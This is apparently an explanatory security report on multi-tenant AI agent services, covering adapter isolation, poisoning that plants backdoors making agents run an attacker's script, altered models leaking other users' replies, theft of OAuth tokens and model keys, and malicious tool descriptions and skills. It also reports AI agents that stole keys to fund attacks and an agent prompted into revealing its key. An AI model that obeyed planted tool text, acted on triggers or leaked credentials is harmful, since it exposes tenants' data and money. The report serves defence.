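Replywell may still want a model that has learned Larkfield's products and tone. Training a full copy for each of 4,000 tenants would cost too much, so many services use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter to go with them. If W is a grid of weights with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

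W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes enterprise services with thousands of adapters on one base model.

The server runs the same base model for every request, then adds the result from the tenant's own adapter. The choice of adapter is therefore an isolation boundary. If the server attaches the travel agency's adapter to Larkfield's request, a shopper who asks about a deposit on a sofa may get the rules for a cancelled holiday, or details the adapter memorised from the agency's conversations. A tenant filter on the document store would not help, because text generated from the weights has no owner label.

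*EdgeLoRA* (2025), a design for running many adapters on small machines, shows how a request could reach the wrong tenant's adapter. When a request names no adapter, the server chooses one by analysing the prompt and checking which adapters are already in memory. That is sensible if one company owns all the adapters, but if they belong to different tenants, a question about deposits might well be matched to the travel agency's adapter. Replywell should use the signed tenant identity to select the adapter and reject any request that lacks one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) similarly proposes making the adapter's identity part of each request's authorisation, but leaves tests that alternate between different owners' adapters to future work.

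Replywell could instead train one adapter on all its tenants' conversations, which would help small tenants with few examples of their own. But every request would then use weights shaped by everyone's data, so routing requests correctly would not keep tenants' data separate. The same problem affects the shared part of any design that combines shared and private parts. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns that a shared module which keeps learning from varied data can mix users' representations and complicate isolation.

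The opposite approach, described in *SEQR* (2025), gives each group of data its own adapter, so permission to use an adapter is also permission to use what it learned from that data. Separate adapters also make it easier to remove a tenant's influence when the tenant leaves. If Larkfield cancels, Replywell can delete Larkfield's adapter, but it would probably have to retrain a pooled adapter without Larkfield's data.

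### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant text in a model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants, which is called data poisoning. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in a prompt. If a model company trains on the planted text, the backdoor reaches every customer that uses the model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much planted text it takes to poison a model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights). Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and random gibberish.

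The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size but failed with 100. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents amounted to only 0.00016% of it. The poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

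Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the backdoor. This matters for Replywell if it trains on support conversations, because any shopper can add text to them.

The study tested a narrow backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but not theft. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, and that defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data and the model afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened one backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any backdoor planted during initial training would survive the later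 training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The backdoor survived and made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The target company's own machines could supply such a path, so the attacker would not need to plant it.

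For the largest model, 92.7% of prompts with such a path produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. A rare string of characters placed in the material the agent read succeeded for 10.5% of prompts. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests. The attack succeeded more often on larger models. The most effective documents stated the malicious rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine repair, which makes them hard to filter out.

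These success rates required about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked, but for only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The researchers also tested only one fixed command, and most commercial models are much larger than theirs.

Clean training does remove some backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the same method lowered the success rate for file paths only from 92.0% to 91.3%. One possible reason is that both teams' preference data taught models to refuse harmful requests. Such training directly counters a backdoor that disables refusals, but may have little effect on one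 that runs a command.

Larkfield and Replywell cannot inspect a model company's training data, so their practical defence is to limit what the agent can do. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, lists of permitted commands and human approval for risky actions. If Larkfield's sandbox cannot reach unknown addresses, a backdoored model can still produce the command, but the download will fail.

### Altered models and unsafe files

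An attacker who can alter a finished model can target its other users without poisoning its training. Küchler and colleagues added a few operations to a model's computation graph, the list of calculations that turns a prompt into a reply. A short command at the start of the attacker's prompt then made the model copy another user's reply from the same batch, or replace it with one the attacker chose. To recover the other user's prompt, the attacker had to steer the model into repeating it, which was less reliable.

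If Replywell ran such a model, an upstream compromise would cause a cross-tenant leak even if all of Replywell's filters were correct. Küchler and colleagues built a checker that can prove from the graph that one prompt in a batch cannot affect another. The checker would not detect poisoned weights, because a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents works without one prompt affecting another.

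Simply loading a model file can also do harm. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run during loading, with the loading program's access to data and credentials. Other formats, such as safetensors, store only the weights and a description of them, so loading them does not run hidden code. But the weights may still contain a backdoor, and the model may come with separate code that the customer has to run. Truong-Le and colleagues list model components, datasets and configuration files among the reusable parts that can carry malicious content from one organisation to another.

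Reused names are another risk. Public repositories usually identify a model by the owner's name and the model's name. If the owner deletes the account and the repository lets a stranger register the old name, a program that requests the model by name may download the stranger's files. Replywell can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the version it tested, along with a hash of the files, and rejecting anything that does not match. A matching hash shows that the files have not changed since the test, but not that they were safe when tested.

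### One attack text, many agents

When many agents use one model, they may all fail in the same way. Suppose each of Replywell's 4,000 agents has a 1% chance of obeying a particular malicious text. If the agents respond independently, about 40 will obey it, and almost certainly no more than 70. If they always obey or resist together, there is a 99% chance that none will obey and a 1% chance that all 4,000 will. The average is 40 either way, but only in the second case could the text realistically expose every tenant at once.

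Real agents fall somewhere in between. They have different instructions, tools and documents, and a model may answer the same prompt differently a second time. There is some evidence that attacks carry over to new settings. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked in agents whose prompt format did not appear in the poisoned documents, and it worked as well on new file paths as on those in the documents.

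Attacks carry over less predictably between different models. Ahmed and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request to continue *Harry Potter*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied only after 258 variations of the request, and GPT-4.1 after 5,179. Neither study tested the same malicious text on several companies' agents, so neither shows how often one text would work across agents like Larkfield's.

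A provider that uses several models, as Intercom may do within a single product, can reduce the number of agents that one text affects. But it then depends on more suppliers, any of which an attacker could compromise.

### Changes of model and shared fixes

Replywell's security tests apply only to the model it tested. If the model company changes that model without notice but keeps its name, an agent that resisted 200 malicious texts in March may obey some of them in June. A provider can often avoid this by requesting a fixed version, but only until the model company retires it.

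A reseller can also change the model. Replywell might pay a gateway for a large model and receive replies from a smaller one, or from a compressed copy that costs less to run. The replies could look normal even if the substitute is easier to manipulate. Some compression methods could also introduce the batch leak caused by dynamic quantization. If the substitute comes from a different company, Larkfield's data goes to a supplier whose terms on training Replywell hasn't checked.

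Replywell cannot inspect the weights behind a gateway, but it can send the same prompts to the gateway and to the model company and compare the results. Suppose the genuine model follows 2% of a set of malicious texts and a substitute follows 10%. With 200 attempts on each, Replywell would expect about 4 successes from the genuine model and 20 from the substitute, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If the substitute followed only 3%, the expected counts would be 4 and 6, too close to tell the models apart. The test prompts should resemble normal traffic, because a dishonest reseller could send obvious tests to the genuine model.

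Sharing a model also has a security advantage, because one fix can protect every customer. If the model company trains the model to resist a new attack, or adds a filter in front of it, Larkfield and the travel agency both benefit without doing anything. If 4,000 tenants each ran their own model, some would probably never install the fix.

But a shared fix may be slow to arrive. Ahmed and colleagues told the four model companies about their method in September 2025, and 90 days later it still worked on some of the systems. A fix to the weights also doesn't reach customers who stay on an older version. If Replywell uses adapters, it may have to retrain them for the new weights and test them again. Staying on an older version keeps past test results valid but leaves its flaws in place, so Replywell should test each new version promptly and accept improvements to filters outside the model straight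 away.

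## Access tokens and keys held by agent vendors

A thief who copies the token that gives access to Larkfield's sales records can steal them without using Replywell's agent or its model, so the theft could happen even if Replywell tested every new model promptly. Vendors of hosted agents keep two main kinds of credential for their customers, OAuth tokens and API keys. An API key lets a program use a paid service, often a language model, at the key owner's expense.

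### How a customer connects an agent

Suppose Larkfield keeps its sales records with an online database company and wants its support agent to read them. A Larkfield administrator clicks "Connect" in Replywell's dashboard, and the browser opens the database company's website. The administrator signs in there, so Replywell never sees the password.

The website then shows a consent screen that names Replywell and lists the permissions it has requested, called scopes, such as "read contacts" or "send email". If the administrator approves, the website sends the browser back to Replywell with a single-use code. Replywell's server exchanges this code, along with a secret that identifies Replywell, for two tokens.

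The agent sends the access token with every request, and the database checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action. Access tokens often last about an hour. Replywell uses the refresh token, which may last for months, to obtain new ones. Without it, the administrator would have to approve the connection again each time an access token expired.

Larkfield can't grant less than the smallest scope the database company offers. If that is "read all records", the agent can read all of them, even if it only needs last month's. Many consent screens also only let an administrator accept or reject all the requested scopes together, so one who wants the agent to look up orders may have to let it edit them too.

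API keys are simpler and usually cruder than access tokens. The customer copies a long string from one company's website and pastes it into another's settings. Many keys then work until someone cancels them. Ted Shorter of the security company Keyfactor calls them effectively "fixed passwords" in IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026).

### Why a thief needs no password

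The database accepts an ordinary OAuth token from anyone who presents it. A thief doesn't need a password or the extra code that many companies send to an employee's phone, because the administrator has already signed in and approved the connection. Changing the password may not cancel the token.

The thief's requests also look like the agent's, because the database logs them under Replywell's name and a support agent normally reads thousands of orders. The network address the requests come from, or an unusual volume at an unusual hour, may reveal the theft.

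A stolen refresh token is normally useless without the secret that identifies Replywell. But Replywell's servers need both, so an attacker who breaks into them may well find both.

Replywell holds such tokens for thousands of tenants. It may protect them better than a furniture shop could, but an attacker has reason to put far more effort into stealing the whole collection than any one tenant's token, and Larkfield can't inspect how Replywell stores them. Vendors also accumulate their customers' model keys. In May 2026, an attacker got into an AWS account at Braintrust, a company that helps developers test AI applications. SecurityWeek reports that Braintrust advised all its customers to replace the organisation-level model keys they used with it.

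### Calculating the reach of a theft

Suppose a thief copies the tokens of N customers. Each token covers S records and lets its holder read r records an hour, and it goes on working for T hours after the theft. The thief can't copy more records than the token covers, so the reach is at most

N × min(S, rT)

Suppose 1,000 of Replywell's 4,000 tenants have connected their sales records, and each tenant has 500,000 records. Each token can read up to 20,000 records an hour, and the tokens are canceled after ten days (240 hours). That is enough time to read 4.8 million records per tenant, so the thief can read all 500 million records held by the 1,000 tenants. The table shows what happens when Replywell or its tenants change one thing. All the figures are invented.

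| Arrangement | Records per customer | Customers exposed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scope, 240 hours | 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |
| Scope covers only the last 90 days (25,000 records) | 25,000 | 1,000 | 25 million |
| Token works for 24 hours | 480,000 | 1,000 | 480 million |
| Token works for 1 hour | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 million |
| Narrow scope and 1 hour | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 million |
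| 300 customers accept only Replywell's network addresses | 500,000 | 700 | 350 million |
| All customers accept only Replywell's network addresses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shortening the token's lifetime from ten days to one hardly helps, because the thief needs only 25 hours to copy everything. Expiry limits the theft only if the token expires before the copying finishes.

The one-hour figure also assumes that the thief cannot get new access tokens. With a working refresh token, the thief could again reach 500 million, or 25 million if the scope is narrow. This is a good reason to use both limits, even though the table shows no gain from adding the narrow scope to the one-hour life.

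Restricting access to Replywell's IP addresses can completely block a thief who connects from somewhere else, but the database will still accept requests that the thief sends from Replywell's own servers.

The formula treats all records alike, even though a record containing a password for another system could be worth more to a thief than all of Larkfield's order records. It also leaves out what a token allows its holder to do, such as send email in Larkfield's name.

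### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. From 8 to 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from many customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

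The intrusion had begun months earlier. According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores code, from March to June. The attacker downloaded code and added a guest user, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft has not disclosed how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

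*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the theft. The thief counted the records in each victim's main tables, exported them in bulk, and searched the results for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the thief mainly wanted credentials. The thief deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived, so victims could still find out what the thief had taken. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had accepted valid tokens.

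Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, was one of the victims. Between 12 and 17 August, the thief copied the text of its support cases. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put keys in support cases, but some paste them in when they want help with a problem. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 API tokens. A customer that had never heard of Drift could therefore have lost a credential through Cloudflare's use of it.

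Salesloft at first said that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected, and on 20 August it worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens for that connection. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised, but those who had relied on Salesloft's first statement had already lost more than a week in which to respond.

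Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had pasted API keys into Drift had to cancel each key at the service that issued it.

The thief also tried a stolen token on Okta, which sells sign-in management software, and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the company's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses, and the thief's was not one of them. Okta has an interest in giving this account, but the control that blocked the thief was a Salesforce setting, not an Okta product. Other victims could have used the same setting, because Salesloft had made Drift's addresses available before the attack, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

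This is unusually clear evidence for a defence. The attacker had the same kind of token for Okta as for the companies that lost data, and Okta says the address rule was the most important control. But this is only one case, and the attacker connected from outside Drift's AWS environment. They had already been inside that environment, and requests sent from there might have got through.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

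Most victims of the Drift theft had chosen to connect the product. But in April 2026, an attacker reached keys belonging to customers of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, through an AI tool those customers had no dealings with.

The tool came from Context.ai, which sells AI office software. Someone broke into Context.ai's AWS environment and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some of its individual users, according to the company's statement in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). One token gave access to Vercel's Google Workspace because a Vercel employee used the tool, although Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

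According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker got into an internal environment and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel doesn't explain how the attacker went from access through the tool to control of the whole Google account.

Vercel encrypts every stored variable. If a customer marked a variable as "sensitive", nobody could read its value after it was saved. The attacker read variables without this marking, which the system could still decrypt to plain text. Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers, then found a small number more when it searched its logs again. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

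Context.ai's statement of 19 April 2026 dates the company's breach to March 2026. IT Brew incorrectly dated it to 2024. The date matters because it determines how far back to search the logs. The cause is less certain. The security company Hudson Rock suggested that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February, after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox, according to iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation*. Hudson Rock based this on logs and browser history from the infected machine. Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention this explanation.

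Pipeboard sells tools for managing online advertising and hosts them on Vercel. According to its *Security Update*, it replaced the keys for its Google and Meta advertising connections and its MCP servers as a precaution. If a thief had obtained a working key, businesses that advertise through Pipeboard could also have been harmed because a Vercel employee had tried an AI tool.

Even a careful customer could not have foreseen this from Vercel's list of suppliers, because Vercel had no contract with Context.ai and so would not have listed it. The only record of the connection was the employee's own grant, which Vercel's administrators, but not its customers, could have looked for.

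### Northflank and the resale of model access

Many of the keys that developers keep in environment variables now give access to paid language models, and thieves have started to look for these keys by name. On 30 October 2026, Northflank, another company that hosts applications, told its customers to assume that an attacker had decrypted all their variables.

According to Northflank's *Status Page* (2026), the security company Wiz sent an alert at 11:43 UTC, and Northflank changed its network rules at 12:02. Customers received the first notice at 13:40. By 15:12, several customers had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. When Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) appeared on 1 November, Northflank had still not published how the attacker got in or how many customers were affected.

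Customers had to revoke the old key at the company that issued it, as well as change the value stored at Northflank. *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation*, from menow.fr, explains that the old key keeps working until its owner revokes it.

Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two other cases in which Wiz traced how thieves used such keys. Nobody has tied either case to Northflank. In both, someone tested the key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. One key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked, until the fourth day, when a burst of about 800,000 calls in 30 hours began. The other reappeared after seven days, in what looked like a resale operation, and received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours.

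No customer could realistically have replaced a key in the first half-hour, but replacing it within three days would have avoided nearly all the cost, which Wiz put at more than $100,000 for the two cases together. An unexplained request from an unfamiliar address is therefore worth an alarm, even if it costs a fraction of a cent.

The delay between testing a stolen key and using it heavily fits a trade in which one group steals keys and another sells access. Google's researchers call the sellers LLM Mixers because they combine many stolen accounts into one service. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one called Jet Night, which offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google infers from the price that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. One of Jet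 Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

That is almost $2 a call, compared with about four cents in the two cases Wiz traced. A limit on spending would therefore be a better safeguard than a limit on the number of calls, but either must be enforced quickly to help. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed them down. Many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers.

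Demand for stolen AI accounts appears to be growing. Their average advertised price more than doubled during 2026, according to Google figures reported in Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Some thieves use the stolen keys themselves. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found AI agents that spent a month breaking into exposed AI applications, pooling the keys they stole and using them to pay for more attacks.

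At least 14 platforms for building or hosting AI applications reported incidents between the start of October and early November, according to Infobae. Wiz found no flaw common to the incidents and not enough evidence to blame one group. Zeabur, whose breach in August had also exposed customers' variables, announced that it would close as a result.

The best-documented of the October attacks hit Railway, another hosting company. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* summarises Railway's report. The attacker decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces (about 100,000) and searched for variable names that matched AI companies' keys. The estimated charges were $740,000. Amazon and Google have begun issuing refunds, while OpenRouter is applying its no-refund terms. Railway has promised to cover any charges the model companies do not refund.

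Larkfield's risk depends on who owns the key. If Replywell pays for the model through its own account, a thief who steals the key runs up Replywell's bill. If Larkfield opens its own account and gives Replywell the key, Larkfield gets a separate KV cache, but it also pays for the thief's usage if the key is stolen from Replywell. A low spending limit would contain the loss, but it could also shut off the support agent on a busy day in December.

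### What the defences cost

Using short-lived tokens is the most common advice, but also the hardest to reconcile with an agent that runs all night. If Replywell stops using refresh tokens, someone at Larkfield has to keep approving the connection, and the agent stops whenever that person is away. As a compromise, the database company can issue a new refresh token each time Replywell uses the old one. If a thief and Replywell both present the same token, the company can tell that it has been copied and cancel the grant. The drawback is an occasional false alarm when a network fault loses the new token, after which Larkfield has to reconnect.

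A token can also be bound to the program that requested it. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), Replywell's server creates a private key and a matching public key, and the token records which public key it is bound to. The server signs each request with the private key. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature, so the database refuses the request. Okta, which sells products that support DPoP, argues that DPoP prevents the kind of replay of stolen tokens that the Drift theft depended on.

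The argument is sound as long as the thief can't reach the private key. If Replywell stores the key in the same database as the tokens, a thief will take both, so the key belongs in a vault or a hardware module that signs requests without releasing it. Binding barely affects Larkfield's staff in daily use, but it makes more work for developers, because Replywell and every service its agent connects to must support the method.

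Address restrictions need less new software but more administration. Okta had to send all its employees' traffic through a private network with fixed addresses, and it says that many online services offer no such restriction. Some vendors can't supply a fixed list of addresses. If a customer's connection to Salesforce fails, Sonar's *What should I do if I have Strict IP Restrictions?* recommends relaxing the rule for Sonar's application, because Sonar's servers on AWS use a wide range of addresses. Customers should also find out when the service checks the address. Okta's own sign-in product checks it when the user logs in but not when a program later uses a refresh token, so the restriction wouldn't stop a stolen refresh token.

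Storing secrets so that they can't be read back after they are saved would have protected the customers in the Vercel case, and there is no evidence that the attacker read any variable marked sensitive. A small but irritating drawback is that a developer who forgets a value can't look it up and has to issue a new key, then update every program that uses the old one. An attacker who can run code inside the customer's application can still read the secret, because the application must receive the real value when it runs.

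Encryption alone does not protect stored data from an attacker who can also get the means to decrypt it. Railway encrypted its customers' variables, but an attacker reached a machine holding a credential that could decrypt them. To get there, the attacker used another credential that Railway had meant only for build tasks such as uploading packaged programs. An internal system accepted it for much more. Limiting what a credential can be used for only works if the service receiving it enforces the limit.

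The key an agent uses to call its model needs the same care. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lost one when an attacker found an exposed control page for an agent and prompted the agent to reveal the key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and spent roughly $600,000 in credits, according to Biometric Update. If an agent calls its model through a proxy that holds the key, the agent can't reveal it.

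None of these measures applies to a connection that everyone has forgotten. In October 2026, attackers took over two accounts at Qubole, a data-processing company, and used them to enter the AWS accounts of dozens of its customers. Playtech.ro's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii* reports that some of those customers had never revoked access that they had granted Qubole and no longer used.

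The remedy is an inventory of each grant's vendor, approver, scopes and date of last use. Larkfield has to build it from the lists kept by its email, database and cloud providers, since an agent vendor's dashboard shows only that vendor's connections and may show nothing once the contract ends. The inventory should include grants made by individual employees, like the one at Vercel. Requiring an administrator's approval for new grants would keep the list short, but staff would wait days to try a tool that takes a minute to connect, and some would use a personal account instead.

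Cancelling an old grant can break something still in use, because a connection that looks idle may run a report once a quarter. If the service lets Larkfield restore a suspended grant, Larkfield could suspend a doubtful one first and see whether anyone complains. Otherwise someone has to find out what the grant was for before cancelling it.

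## Tools and skills written by third parties

An inventory of grants lists the outside services Larkfield's agent can reach, but not the text those services put into the agent's prompt. Third-party tools and skills both add such text. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, for doing a task.

### How an agent learns of a tool

Suppose Larkfield wants its agent to answer questions about deliveries, so it connects a parcel-tracking tool from an outside software firm. The firm's MCP server supplies the tool's name, its arguments and a description in ordinary English. Replywell's harness copies these into the prompt, next to Replywell's own instructions and the shopper's message. When a shopper asks where a sofa is, the model picks the tool whose description best fits the question, and the harness adds the tool's result to the prompt.

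Skills load in stages. At first the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. If a skill fits the task, the agent reads its full instructions, and runs its code only when needed. That code runs wherever the agent runs, which for Larkfield is Replywell's sandbox, whereas a tool's code runs on the server that offers the tool.

Ordinary software has documentation too, but the documentation cannot act. A program's output depends on its code and its input:

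output = F(code, input)

A programmer reads a library's documentation while writing the program, but the documentation is not part of F. If someone adds the sentence "send all orders to this address" to it, the running program behaves exactly as before. An agent's next action depends on everything in its prompt. The probability of an action a is

P(a | instructions, d₁, …, dₙ, conversation)

where d₁ to dₙ are the descriptions of the connected tools. Changing one description can change the probability of every action, including calls to other tools. Inspecting a tool's code therefore cannot show that the tool is safe. A tool can even do harm without the agent ever calling it, because its description is in the prompt from the start.

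*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, likewise finds no counterpart to this attack in traditional software. The contrast is fading, though, because a library's documentation can also steer a coding agent that reads it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification advises developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

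### Five kinds of attack

A malicious tool description contains instructions for the model. For example, the tracking tool's description might contain an instruction to include the shopper's full order history in every lookup. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a tool that offered a "Fact of the Day" could extract a user's entire WhatsApp history this way. It also cites a test on 45 real MCP servers in which such attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, an older OpenAI model whose skill at following instructions made it easier to attack.

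A tool can return malicious instructions in its results even if its author is honest. For example, a package tracker that returns a courier's delivery notes will also return any instructions someone has typed into them. Nobody can review a result in advance, because it doesn't exist until the agent calls the tool.

In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attacker can combine the two. They used a language model to write names and descriptions that would make an agent choose a tool, then to refine the results until the agent obeyed them. On the model used for this tuning, the agent called the malicious tool in 93.6% of runs, and attacks to steal data, alter files or disrupt the task succeeded in 74.4%. On four other models, without further tuning, the figures fell to 63.6% and 24.5%. The lower figures better indicate the risk from an attacker who doesn't know which model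 Replywell uses. Another version of the attack kept the agent doing needless work and raised its token costs to 32.4 times the normal level on the first model, but only 2.7 times on the others.

A look-alike tool copies the name or description of a trusted one. A Larkfield employee may install it by mistake, or an agent connected to several servers may call it instead of the real one. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the agent's mistake to the fact that MCP has no mandatory check that ties a tool to its provider. A look-alike needs no suspicious instructions, because it can return correct tracking data while keeping a copy of every address it receives.

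A tool that was harmless when Larkfield approved it can become harmful through a later change. The owner may have planned the change, or may have lost control of the server. Acharya and Gupta also include in this category a return to an old version with known flaws, and a series of small extensions that together give the tool far more power than anyone approved.

Two tools that are harmless separately can also do harm together. If one reads Larkfield's order records and another sends email, an agent can use them to send the records to a stranger, though something must still prompt it to, such as a malicious tool result or a shopper's message. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a demonstration that needed only a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. It concludes that risk belongs to the whole session and not to any single server. An agent with 20 tools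 has 20 × 19 = 380 ways to pass one tool's output to another, and reviewing each tool separately covers none of them.

### Registries and hosted tool servers

Larkfield could get its tracking tool from the firm that wrote it, but many customers use an intermediary, such as a registry or a hosted tool server. A registry is a public site that lists skills or tools for others to install. A hosted tool server is one that a company runs for many customers. Either can connect customers who have nothing else in common. If the travel agency left Replywell for another vendor, it might still share a tool host with Larkfield.

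An attacker who takes over a registry can replace any skill stored there, and the change reaches everyone who installs or updates that skill afterwards. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, assumes that such an attacker cannot forge an author's digital signature without the author's key.

A compromised tool host is worse because it handles every call. An attacker who controls it could read what each customer's agent sends, alter the descriptions and results that each agent receives, and use any access tokens the host stores, all without the customer installing an update. The attacker could also choose victims, for example by sending an altered description to Larkfield and the original to a security reviewer.

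*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that made the agent send every matching request through an attacker's server, which received share symbols, portfolio identifiers and any session tokens. A bug in Asana's own tool server exposed customers' data to other customers, and an attacker who controlled a shared host could do the same deliberately.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, tool lists no longer vary between connections under the July revision of MCP. Replywell could therefore request the list through two unrelated accounts with the same permissions and treat any difference as a warning. This check would not reveal a change made for everyone. If the altered list was marked as safe to share across users, Replywell might also store it and pass it to all its tenants.

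### What the large scans counted

Coding agents began to support skills in October 2025, and public marketplaces soon listed tens of thousands of them. In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces for *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). They removed duplicates, near-empty files and other unusable entries, analysed the remaining 31,132, and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

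The study defined vulnerabilities broadly to include deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that are merely risky, because its detector could not reliably tell these apart. In a sample examined by category, the most common problem was a skill that didn't specify which version of another software package it needed, which the study rated as low severity. About 5.2% of all the skills had patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent, but the study did not confirm the intent. In a hand-checked set of 200 skills, the detector was right about 86.7% of those it flagged and caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones.

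In January 2026, a team with the same lead author searched 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces for ones that were actually malicious (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). They picked out 4,287 suspicious skills, ran each in a container with fake passwords and keys, and watched what it did. Of the 762 that did something suspicious, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original 98,380. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed all 157.

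The 26.1% is therefore not the share of skills that attack their users. The 0.16% is a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. In a sample of suspicious skills that the team had not confirmed as malicious, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which suggests about 80 more attacks among all the unconfirmed skills. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off in time, so the team could not tell what they would have done.

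The January scan also found that 84.2% of the flaws in the 157 malicious skills were in the written instructions and only 8.5% were in the code. A scanner built to inspect code would miss most of these flaws.

Other registries have had much higher rates. In early 2026, the security company Koi (2026) found that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the personal assistant OpenClaw, were malicious (12%). According to Bhardwaj, a single campaign, ClawHavoc, produced 335 of them. By mid-February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, including fake security scanners, among more than 10,700.

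Counts of malicious skills depend heavily on how often a few attackers upload copies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counts each re-uploaded copy separately. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 86.3% of 703 malicious ClawHub skills used an old method of spreading malware, offering a useful task but requiring the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

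### Scanners that disagree

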